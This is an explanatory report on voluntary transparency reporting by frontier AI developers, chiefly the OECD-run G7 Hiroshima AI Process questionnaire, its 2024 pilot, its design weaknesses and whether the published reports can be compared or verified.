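# Voluntary transparency reporting by frontier AI developers: how the reporting frameworks are built and tested, and whether the reports can be compared

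## What voluntary transparency reports are and where they came from

In voluntary transparency reporting, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish accounts of how they test their systems and manage the risks, without being legally required to. Some companies write these accounts in whatever form they like. Others answer a common questionnaire, and the answers appear in one place. The main questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic and social policy, runs the questionnaire. Companies could first submit answers in February 2025, and the OECD (2026) launched a streamlined second version in May 2026.

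### The developers and what outsiders can see

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes. General-purpose models can write, program and analyse rather than perform one fixed task. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI as examples for March 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies on their safety practices rather than their models' capabilities, gave its highest grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

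Anyone can pay for access to a finished model and test it, but this reveals little about the data the company trained it on, the tests staff ran before release, or who in the company can stop a release. Customers also cannot see how well the company protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour and that a thief could copy. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity in key areas", including data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after release.

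In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, bases its account of this on what the three developers reported. Because the tests were internal, outsiders could not easily have learned that the question had come up if the companies had not disclosed it.

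### Three kinds of document

OpenAI has published all three of the documents that readers most often confuse.

A *model report* covers one model. Companies usually call it a model card or a system card. An early example is OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, which describes the risks the company looked for and what outside experts found when they tried to get harmful answers from the model.

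In a *safety framework*, a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and says what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. These were once the only three detailed examples, according to *Common Elements*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Bengio and colleagues count at least 12 companies that had a framework by November 2025. A framework can state precisely what a company promises without showing whether the company kept that promise for any particular model.

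An *organisation-wide report* describes practices across a company, such as who assesses risks, how news of an incident reaches management and what the security rules are. The answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire are mostly of this kind. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as "a bird's-eye view" of how an institution develops and deploys AI, one that connects documents about single models to the decisions behind them. OpenAI's report of April 2025 has 30 pages, Anthropic's has 10, Google's 28 and Microsoft's 60, by Bogen and colleagues' count. These differences suggest that the companies did not all understand the task in the same way.

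For testing by outsiders, for example, the model report should state who tested the model and what they found. The safety framework explains when the company intends to bring in outside testers, and the organisation-wide report explains whether it does so routinely. None of the three replaces the others, although they overlap in practice, and some companies fill an organisation-wide report with links to their model reports.

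### From promises to a questionnaire

Organisation-wide reporting grew out of a run of voluntary promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the United States government, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed, among other things, to red-team their models (to have experts attack a model in order to find its flaws), to guard unreleased weights and to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound. The sixth commitment was in effect a recipe for a model report. For every significant new model the company would publish

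- the safety evaluations it had conducted, with dangerous capabilities included as far as it was responsible to disclose them;
- limitations in performance that affect what the model is fit for;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as bias;
- the results of adversarial testing.

The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company did not have to report on a model slightly weaker than its best rival's. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Apple signed in July 2024.

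The White House created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had themselves made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. For model weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

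Those zeros are hard to interpret. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public document, but apart from the sixth commitment, the companies had never promised to publish their evidence. A company that guards its weights well without disclosing how gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making disclosure part of the commitments. Companies might, for example, publish a report six months after signing that states what they did about each commitment.

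The G7 had by then moved some way in that direction. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" for discussions on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, by the end of the year. The process's main product for developers was a code of conduct, published that October. In December the G7's digital ministers endorsed the code as part of a larger package, which also included principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI.

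The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 voluntary actions, from testing for risks throughout development to protecting personal data. Action 3, which repeats the opening of the White House's sixth commitment almost word for word, calls on organisations to publicly report their systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use. Action 5 goes beyond individual models and calls on organisations to disclose their governance and risk management policies, including who is responsible for what. The governments also promised to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable" for carrying out the actions, a promise with no counterpart in the White House commitments.

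G7 ministers took up the promise in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency. They agreed to develop, with the OECD's support, ways of monitoring how organisations that choose to follow the code apply it. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a G7 working group then called on the OECD to identify and develop suitable mechanisms. The OECD wrote a questionnaire based on the 11 actions and tested it with companies in mid-2024.

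A separate set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, produced the wave of safety frameworks. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to them. Besides the large American developers, the signatories included Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

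The Seoul signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would still share more detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The text does not provide for anyone outside the company to decide when the exception applies.

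The Seoul frameworks were due by the summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The same month, on 7 February, the OECD (2025) launched the Hiroshima reporting framework and invited first reports by 15 April. Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete one. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). Meta and xAI, which had both signed in Seoul, were not among the thirteen.

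### Consistency, comparability and verification

In its announcement, the OECD said that companies would for the first time be able to provide "comparable information" about how they manage risk. Readers can easily overinterpret that phrase, and three terms help distinguish its possible meanings.

*Consistency* means that organisations understand a question in the same way and answer it in the same form. *Comparability* means that a reader can tell from two reports how the organisations' practices or results differ. *Verification* means that someone other than the reporting organisation has checked a claim against evidence.

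Suppose two companies tick "yes" on a questionnaire next to "Do outside experts test your models before release?", and both take "outside experts" to mean people not on their staff. Their answers are consistent, but nobody has checked them. One company may have given a specialist firm two months with its model and the other may have given a university group a weekend, and readers could not tell this from the answers.

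If the same two companies answered in their own words, the first might count paid contractors as outsiders and describe in a paragraph how one contractor tested its latest model for ten days. The second might count only government institutes and provide a table listing one institute, the company's latest model and thirty days of testing. These answers are inconsistent because the companies interpreted the question differently and used different formats. Readers can still compare them because both show who did the testing and for how long, though both accounts could be false.

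Or suppose the first company writes only that it uses outside experts "where appropriate", while the second thinks the question is about customers who try a product early. Even if an auditor checks the first company's contracts and test records and confirms its statement, the answer is still useless for comparison, because "where appropriate" could mean every release or one in ten.

The properties affect one another. Answers in the same form are easier to compare, and a vague claim gives an auditor little to check. But a change to a questionnaire can improve one property without changing the others. More tick-boxes, for instance, would make answers more uniform but no more likely to be true. The Hiroshima framework does not include verification. The OECD says on its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them.

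### What the reports are for

Governments, the OECD and outside researchers claim three main benefits for this kind of reporting. The first in the official texts is accountability, which the G7 gave as the reason for monitoring in the code of conduct and the OECD repeated at the launch. The reasoning is that when a company states publicly what it does, regulators, journalists and its own employees can compare its conduct with what it said. Verification matters most for this purpose, because a false statement that nobody can check puts no pressure on the company.

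The reports are also meant to help companies learn from one another. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* page refers to "identifying and disseminating good practices", and the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* adds that preparing a report helps a company compare itself with its peers. A developer setting up its first red team can look at how others have organised theirs. For this purpose, detail matters more than uniformity, because one frank and specific report could help that developer even if no other company had answered in the same way.

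The reports are also meant to help customers choose. By customers, Bogen and colleagues mainly mean businesses that buy AI from a developer and build it into their own products or operations. These buyers want to know how a supplier tests its models, how it handles faults and incidents, where its data comes from and whether anyone independent has audited it, and they may want some of that written into the contract. Comparability matters most here, because a bank choosing between two suppliers needs to see how they differ.

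## How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

### Who wrote the questions

The G7 governments commissioned the Hiroshima questionnaire, and the OECD's permanent staff (the secretariat) drafted it and now administer it. A working group of G7 digital and technology policy officials oversaw the drafting. According to the UK government, the OECD presented a first draft after months of work with the member governments and outside contributors. It then piloted the draft with 20 organisations and revised it into version 1.0.

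Businesses, academics, civil society groups and research institutes advised on the questions, and 17 organisations sat on a task force. According to the OECD's list in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, 14 of the 17 were companies or parts of companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText. The other three were DFKI, a German AI research centre; LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory; and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

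Most of the seats therefore went to the kind of organisation that would later have to answer the questions. Companies know which records they keep, so they can warn the drafters about questions that nobody could answer. They also have an interest in questions they can answer without embarrassment. Neither the G7 nor the OECD says in its accounts of the drafting which member asked for what, so outsiders cannot tell how much that interest shaped the wording. In the *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), a guide for organisations that want to report, Muneki Nemoto of NTT writes that his company treats AI risk management as an area for collaboration, not competition.

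Task force members were not required to submit a report. Fewer than half of the 17 members had done so when Bogen and colleagues published their study in January 2026. Meta, Mistral AI and Databricks are not on the handbook's list of the 24 organisations that had reported by November 2025.

### From 11 actions to 39 questions

The secretariat regrouped the code's 11 actions into seven sections. Version 1.0 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* shows which actions each section draws on.

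| Section | Actions of the code | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | 7, 10 | 2 |
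| 6. Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks | 1, 7, 8 | 4 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 9 | 4 |

Five of the seven sections draw on Action 10, on international technical standards, and four draw on Action 4, on sharing information about risks and incidents, so respondents meet much the same question more than once. Questions 1g and 4h both cover whether the organisation uses technical standards, the first to identify and assess risks and the second in its risk management policies. Questions 4e and 4f both cover how it shares information about incidents. Some of this repetition remained after the pilot, although 14 participants had asked the OECD to merge repetitive questions.

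Of the 39 questions, the OECD marked only question 1d for a yes-or-no answer. That question is about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Respondents answer the rest in free text, although many of these are also worded as yes-or-no questions, and 14 of the 39 begin with "Does your organization".

Action 6 of the code, on security, shows how the drafters turned an action into questions. In it, the G7 calls for robust controls against outside attackers, physical intruders and disloyal staff, and specifies what those controls should include. Nearly all of these details reappear in question 2g, which has five parts.

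| What Action 6 calls for | What question 2g asks |
|---|---|
| Assess cybersecurity risks and adopt policies and solutions adequate to them | (i) "How does your organization assess cybersecurity risks", and how does it put policies in place to improve cybersecurity? |
| Store and work with model weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access | (ii) How does it protect its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights"? What measures secure the places where staff store and handle weights, algorithms and datasets? |
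| Have a process for managing vulnerabilities | (iii) "What is your organization's vulnerability management process?" Does it act on the vulnerabilities it identifies? |
| Review security measures regularly, so that they stay at "a high standard" | (iv) "How often are security measures reviewed?" |
| Establish a "robust insider threat detection program" | (v) "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" |

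A company that answered all five parts in detail would give readers a fair picture of its security, but the wording does not require that much. The code calls for a robust insider-threat programme, yet under part (v) a company need only say whether it has one. Under part (iv), it must say how often reviews happen, but not who conducts them or what standard they apply. No part covers how many people can access the weights, or whether the company expects its defences to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Companies have good reason to keep some of this secret, since a thief could use a detailed description of the defences.

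The form's layout makes it even easier to answer question 2g only in part. In the week of the launch, the OECD (2025) posted a sample report for an invented "ExampleCompany", filled with placeholder text, in which all five parts of the question share a single answer. A company could fill that space with a paragraph on access controls without mentioning insiders.

The questionnaire omits more of the detail in Action 1, which covers finding and reducing risks. The code lists seven kinds of risk that developers should attend to when they test, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. None of these three appears in the 39 questions. In question 1a, developers describe how they define and classify risks, and the only example given is "unreasonable risks". In question 1c, they describe how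 they test a system before moving it beyond development. A frontier AI developer could complete version 1.0 without stating whether it checks its models for help with biological weapons, although three developers strengthened their safeguards over that risk in 2025.

Some of the vagueness comes from the code itself. The G7 qualified many of the code's actions with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the drafters kept a few of these phrases. For example, question 3d asks whether the organisation provides information about the sources of its training data "as appropriate", so a company that considers most such disclosure inappropriate can truthfully answer yes.

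### Who may report, and on what terms

According to the OECD's FAQ on the version 1.0 website, an organisation can report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy), or that has adhered to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. China met none of these conditions in 2025, so Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent could not report from their home country.

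The requirement about what the organisation does is far easier to meet. The code is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models", but for the reporting framework, Bogen and colleagues give the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition includes an ordinary spam filter. The questionnaire does not define the term, although nine participants in the pilot had asked for explanations of "advanced AI systems" and other key terms, according to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Organisations that only deploy AI built by others may also report.

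A qualifying organisation fills in an online form, which the OECD expects to take three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can find the information and coordinate. In the sample report, the first section is followed by an entry for further comments and an attached document. The organisation must answer every question, but in practice "not applicable" counts as an answer, and Bogen and colleagues found several reports that used it repeatedly.

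Organisations finish by ticking a box to attest that the information is "accurate and truthful at the time of submission" to the best of their knowledge. The downloadable questionnaire has no field for the name or position of the person who vouches for this, and the tick doesn't show whether that person has read the answers.

The OECD then publishes the whole report under the respondent's name. It tells respondents to leave out confidential and proprietary information, so a report can contain only what the company is willing to let its competitors read. Koichi Takagi of KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, explains in the handbook that staff had a generative AI model draft answers to the questions from public sources, then checked the drafts themselves. This method avoided leaking secrets. It also suggests that a diligent outsider could have assembled much of such a report without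 the company's help, although the company's confirmation has some value.

Participants in the pilot had asked for a choice of disclosure levels, such as allowing the OECD to publish only aggregate results. Full publication serves readers better, because they cannot compare companies using aggregate results. But the OECD explained that the governments kept the pilot answers secret because secrecy encouraged "open and candid input" about difficulties. This suggests that companies will be more guarded in answers that are published.

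Under the FAQ, organisations must submit a new report at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for additional submissions in between. When the OECD published the first reports in 2025, its *A milestone in international AI transparency* only "encouraged" organisations to update them annually. The difference matters little in practice, since the only penalty for missing the deadline is possible removal from a web page.

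These terms predate the later version of the framework. On 19 February 2025, twelve days after the launch, a post by lawyers at the firm Covington on the blog Inside Global Tech described the secretariat's checks and the limits of the listing. The OECD later carried the rules over almost word for word into its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

### What the secretariat checks and what a listing means

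Before a report goes online, the secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible. It does not check the substance. If a company links to its safety framework, the secretariat checks that the link opens, but readers must judge whether the document supports the answer.

The OECD also reserves the right to request supporting information that it will not publish. It says in the same FAQ that it will not assess the substance of reports, so this does not appear to be a power to verify them. The OECD does not explain there what it would do with the information.

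Organisations that commit to the code, complete the questionnaire and pass the secretariat's three checks are listed under the "HAIP Brand", a page with their names, logos and reports. The Italian G7 presidency proposed a brand in 2024 to identify participants. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement of the organisation's practices or systems nor a certificate of compliance with the code. In a disclaimer for the submitted reports, it adds that participation does not amount to compliance or equivalence with other frameworks. Customers who see the OECD's name beside a supplier's logo may well assume that the listing means more than it does.

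The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page on any of four grounds:

- the organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible country;
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for an additional submission;
- it has acted out of line with its report, or has provided information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

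Only the last of these concerns the truth of a report, and it is the hardest to apply, because someone would have to discover the discrepancy and the secretariat does not look for any. The OECD has not explained in its FAQ who would investigate, how a journalist or employee could complain, or whether the company could reply. The rule may even reward vagueness. If a company promises to have outside experts test every model for at least three weeks, allowing them only two would clearly break that promise, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to use outside experts "where appropriate".

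### What the loose design gains and costs

The G7 and the OECD wanted comparable reports, but they also wanted many organisations to take part voluntarily. When it launched the pilot, the OECD (2024) suggested that reporting could become simpler for companies that operate in several countries. When the two goals conflicted, the drafters mostly chose participation.

Open-ended questions let a company that trains its own models, a telecommunications operator that buys them and a consultancy that advises on them each describe what they actually do. Bogen and colleagues note that a single rigid format could be "irrelevant, impossible, or misleading" for some of them. Free-text answers can also capture new practices that the drafters had not thought of, which helps because testing methods change from year to year.

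The OECD's online essay *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* argues more broadly that voluntary frameworks adapt to new technology more easily than binding rules do. Its model is the internet, whose coordinating bodies developed voluntary arrangements that gradually became common reference points. The analogy is weak in one respect. If a device departs from an internet protocol, it may fail to connect, and its maker soon finds out, whereas a transparency report with vague answers is published like any other.

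Free-text answers also take work to write. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Many found the intent of some questions unclear or did not know how much detail to give, and some could not tell whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies. Bogen and colleagues heard that such decisions take time and may deter companies, especially small ones. Participants in the first round suggested drop-down menus and other structured options, which the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* presents as a way to lower the barriers to taking part. This casts doubt on the idea that free text attracts companies and tick-boxes put them off, although the participants who asked for menus had already decided to report, and companies that stayed away might feel differently.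 The OECD moved towards set options in version 2.0.

The broad definition is more likely to have widened participation. It allowed businesses that build on other companies' models to take part, and these businesses are often the direct suppliers of a bank or hospital. Ema and colleagues report that the definition also accommodated small language models, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and AI agents without a change of wording. A narrower definition would need a threshold, such as a level of capability or computing power, and the OECD would have to keep moving it as the technology advanced.

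However, the reports no longer come from one kind of organisation. The first 19 include reports from OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School, a school in South Korea. A question about protecting unreleased model weights is central for a frontier AI developer but doesn't apply to an organisation that has none. Readers who care about the most capable models have to pick out the relevant reports, and the general public may not know which ones those are. The drafters could have avoided this and still let every organisation take part by asking each one to state its role and then showing it the questions that fit. Instead, version 1.0 asked every organisation the same 39 questions.

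Leaving the substance of the reports unchecked keeps the framework cheap. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi note in their handbook that smaller firms can take part because the framework doesn't require an audit like those for international management standards. Checking the reports would require specialists with access to confidential records at every reporting company. The OECD, an organisation of governments, would also have to certify some companies and fail others. In their interview study, Ema and colleagues suggest that external audits might work better through separate mechanisms, and warn that crude scores or rankings could discourage companies from reporting at all. When they showed a sample ranking to companies, officials and academics at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some objected strongly.

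Companies with weak practices have a reason to dislike rankings, so the objections alone do not prove that a ranking would harm the framework. Bogen and colleagues also see a danger in not ranking companies. If outsiders cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, reporting does little for the careful developer's reputation, and that developer has less reason to report again.

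## The 2024 pilot and what it could show

In the summer of 2024, before opening the Hiroshima questionnaire to everyone, the OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations. They filled it in as an online survey, and the OECD invited comments on its content and structure. In its call for participants, the OECD promised not to publish the responses.

### Who took part

The pilot ran for seven weeks, from 19 July to 6 September, according to the OECD's report on the findings and its sign-up page, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024). The G7 overview on the UK government's website gives the start date as 9 July, which is probably a typing error.

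Participants came from ten countries. Six were European (the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Switzerland, Denmark and the Netherlands), and the other four were the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. No participant came from France or Italy, although five of the 17 members of the task force that drafted the questions were French or Italian (Mistral AI, LNE, SaferAI, iGenius and Leonardo). If the OECD counted organisations by their home country, none of these five took part in the pilot.

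The OECD had invited organisations that develop advanced AI systems, but the group that responded was broader. Alongside large technology companies and start-ups, it included research institutes, academic institutions and consulting firms that work on AI compliance and auditing. The OECD's report does not name the participants or give the number of each kind. In its February 2025 launch announcement, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2025), the OECD credited some of the world's largest AI developers with an "instrumental" part in the pilot, but outsiders cannot tell how far any finding reflects the views of frontier AI developers. For example, 12 participants made the same request, but most of them could have been start-ups and consultancies.

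### What participants asked for

The OECD sorted the criticism into six requests and counted how many organisations made each one. The last column of the table compares the requests with version 1.0, which followed in February 2025.

| Request | Organisations (of 20) | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | Overlaps remain; whether there are fewer is unknown |
| Allow more formatting, such as bullet points and hyperlinks | 13 | Met for hyperlinks |
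| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No word limits or example answers |
| Explain key terms | 9 | Not met |
| Align the form with other voluntary schemes | 6 | Any effect is unknown |
| Clarify how responses would be used and shared | 6 | Met for sharing, less clearly for use |

Four of the six organisations in the last row were worried about exposing confidential or commercially sensitive information. Participants also wanted a choice of disclosure levels, but the OECD does not say how many asked for this.

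The OECD does not explain whether these figures come from asking all 20 participants about each issue or from counting the points they happened to raise. If it only counted points raised, 14 is a minimum, since some of the other six may have found the draft repetitive without mentioning it.

The OECD describes what participants praised about the draft but gives no figures. They most often praised its comprehensive coverage of AI governance. Several organisations liked how closely it followed the code of conduct, and several thought it could become an international mechanism for aligning other reporting frameworks with one another. The praise for coverage is a little surprising, because version 1.0 omits biological weapons and other dangers that the code names. Perhaps the participants did not miss these topics, or perhaps the draft included them and the drafters later removed them.

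### What changed in version 1.0

The draft would settle that point, but the OECD did not reproduce it in the report on the pilot or state how many questions it contained. Outsiders can therefore check whether version 1.0 meets a request, but they usually cannot tell whether it comes closer to doing so than the draft did.

The OECD had little time to revise the framework. According to the UK government, G7 members saw the results on 18 September, twelve days after the pilot closed. Ministers discussed them in October and wanted the framework ready by the end of the year. The OECD published its report on the pilot on 19 December and launched version 1.0 of the framework seven weeks later.

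Repetition was the most common complaint, and much of it remained after the pilot. Besides the overlaps already described, question 2a covers the steps an organisation takes to "address risks and vulnerabilities", while 2h covers how it addresses "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks". The second parts of 1e and 1f are both about whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities and incidents to the organisation. About a third of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues studied referred readers back to earlier answers in the same report, and several of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed in 2025 said that the questions overlapped.

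The OECD did better on formatting. Version 1.0 accepts hyperlinks and attached files, though its instructions do not mention bullet points. This helped respondents more than readers. According to Bogen and colleagues, a third of the organisations used links extensively, and some gave a link instead of an answer. If the linked page later changes, readers can't tell what the company was reporting at the time. Pilot participants are likely to ask for whatever makes a form easier to fill in, so the people who will read the answers need a say as well.

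Version 1.0 has no word limits, and the published reports run from 9 to 60 pages. The OECD did not provide model answers. Its sample report contains only placeholder text, and respondents must supply the examples in section 7 of the questionnaire themselves. In November 2025 Ema and colleagues, working outside the OECD, provided a worksheet with a common answer and a more detailed one for each question. They based these on reports that companies had submitted that April, and they warn that the examples are not definitive. Such examples can show newcomers how much detail to give, but they also make it easy to borrow another company's wording, which would make the answers more similar without making the practices more similar. Two months later Bogen and colleagues were still recommending that the framework itself include short examples of good reporting.

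Participants had listed three terms as ambiguous: "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Version 1.0 uses the first two without defining them. The third does not appear in the questions about incidents. The drafters may have dropped the word "significant" to avoid the ambiguity, but respondents must now decide for themselves what counts as an incident. One company might include every case in which a user tricked its model into giving forbidden advice, and another only cases in which somebody came to harm. In response to question 4f, both could truthfully write that they share information about incidents, while sharing very different things.

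The six organisations that wanted better alignment named the White House commitments and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul. The G7 promised to map existing reporting frameworks and streamline the text accordingly. In describing version 1.0, the OECD says it "interoperates with similar initiatives" and mentions risk management frameworks and guidance on responsible business conduct, but neither of the schemes participants had named. Question 3a lists much the same contents for a model report as the White House's sixth commitment, so a signatory could reuse its material. The similarity probably comes from the code of conduct, which predates the pilot. The Seoul signatories had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but version 1.0 has no question about thresholds.

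The OECD settled the question of how to share the reports by publishing each one in full, rather than only aggregate results. It was less clear how readers were meant to use them, and after the first round Bogen and colleagues still found uncertainty about the reports' purpose and audience.

### What a confidential pilot can establish

The G7 governments had a reasonable case for keeping the submissions secret. For example, a company might be unable to answer the question about insider threats because three departments handle the matter and none has the full picture. It could explain this to the OECD in private without risking that the public would think it had no programme.

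Private comments from people who have just filled in a form are good evidence of its faults. In later interviews, companies that had used version 1.0 again complained about overlaps and unclear questions and suggested word or page limits, which supports the pilot's findings. This support is not fully independent, however, because five of the 11 companies interviewed (Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI) had sat on the task force, and some may have taken part in the pilot too.

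Comments on a form are much weaker evidence about the answers it will produce, because people who misread a question without noticing will not report that it was unclear. Question 1d, for example, is about whether an organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. One respondent may think of complaints from its own customers and another of a public database of AI accidents. If both find the question easy and choose "yes", their answers will mean different things, but a survey of their opinions of the form would show no problem.

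The OECD had all 20 sets of answers and may have checked them for such mismatches, but its published report covers only what participants thought of the form. It contains no analysis of whether they understood the questions in the same way, or of how much a reader could learn from their answers. The pilot therefore gave outsiders no evidence that the framework would produce the "comparable information" promised at its launch.

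Keeping the pilot answers secret also limited what the OECD itself could learn. A company that answered a question with a frank paragraph in the pilot might give only a sentence from its website once the answer was public. The four organisations' worries about disclosure were already a reason to expect this.

Some participants may never have moved from the private form to the public one. The pilot had at least one participant each from the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Ema and colleagues' list of reporting organisations for November 2025 includes none from these countries. A parent company's report may cover some of the missing participants, as Google's could cover the London-based Google DeepMind. Others may not have had time to publish a report, or may not have wanted to. People outside the process can't ask them why because they don't know the participants'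 names.

### How a pilot could test the answers

A pilot can test consistency without publishing any company's answers. For example, every participant can fill in the questionnaire for the same invented developer, using a shared file of its test records, security rules and incidents. When real companies describe themselves, their answers may differ because their practices differ or because they understood the question differently. A shared file removes the first cause, so any differences must come from the form and the people filling it in.

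The organisers could also have two readers code the real answers independently. For question 1f, on outside expertise, the readers might record whether each answer shows who the experts were, how long they worked and whether they finished before release. The organisers would then compare the two sets of codes. Simple percentages flatter the result, because two readers who mark "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

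kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each reader decides that 14 of the 20 answers show who the experts were, and the two readers agree on 16 answers. Observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, the probability that both would mark "yes" is 0.7 × 0.7 and that both would mark "no" is 0.3 × 0.3, so expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the readers achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Agreement this low would be a poor basis for telling a customer that one supplier uses named experts and another does not.

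Twenty answers are too few for a precise figure. In this example, the margin of error would run from about 0.1 to 0.9. The readers could instead code the answers to all 39 questions, 780 in total, which would give a more precise overall figure and show which questions caused the most disagreement. The organisers could publish the results for each question without releasing the submissions.

High agreement between readers would not make the answers informative. If 19 of 20 companies wrote that they use outside experts "where appropriate", two readers could agree that none of the 19 had named an expert. The organisers would also need to count how many answers contain the facts a reader needs, and check whether those facts distinguish one company from another. A more direct test would be to give several buyers the same two reports and ask which supplier has outsiders test its models for longer.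 If the buyers disagree or cannot tell, the reports have not let them compare suppliers, which is one of the reports' main purposes.

None of these tests would show whether a company had told the truth. To check that, someone has to compare the company's answers with its internal records. METR has since piloted an assessment that uses confidential evidence.

The tests would also have to be repeated after each revision, because rewriting can introduce new faults. For instance, merging two questions may just put both of them above a single answer box. Question 1e in version 1.0 combines risk metrics, reporting channels and rewards for people who disclose vulnerabilities, and a company can write at length about the first while ignoring the other two. It is not known whether this question resulted from the merging that 14 participants had requested. The OECD ran its second pilot before version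 2.0, after organisations had been publishing answers to the first version for about a year.

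## The first public reports and their uses

### Who reported in 2025

MGOIT, a Romanian business with fewer than ten employees, was the first organisation to publish a report under version 1.0. The OECD's list of submissions dates the report 15 February 2025, eight days after the launch. Thirteen more organisations met the 15 April deadline, with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reporting on the last day. Google, SoftBank, KDDI, Fujitsu and Rakuten had reported by 23 April, bringing the total to 19. The 19 included twelve of the thirteen companies that had pledged before the launch to report. The other, Amazon, reported at the end of October.

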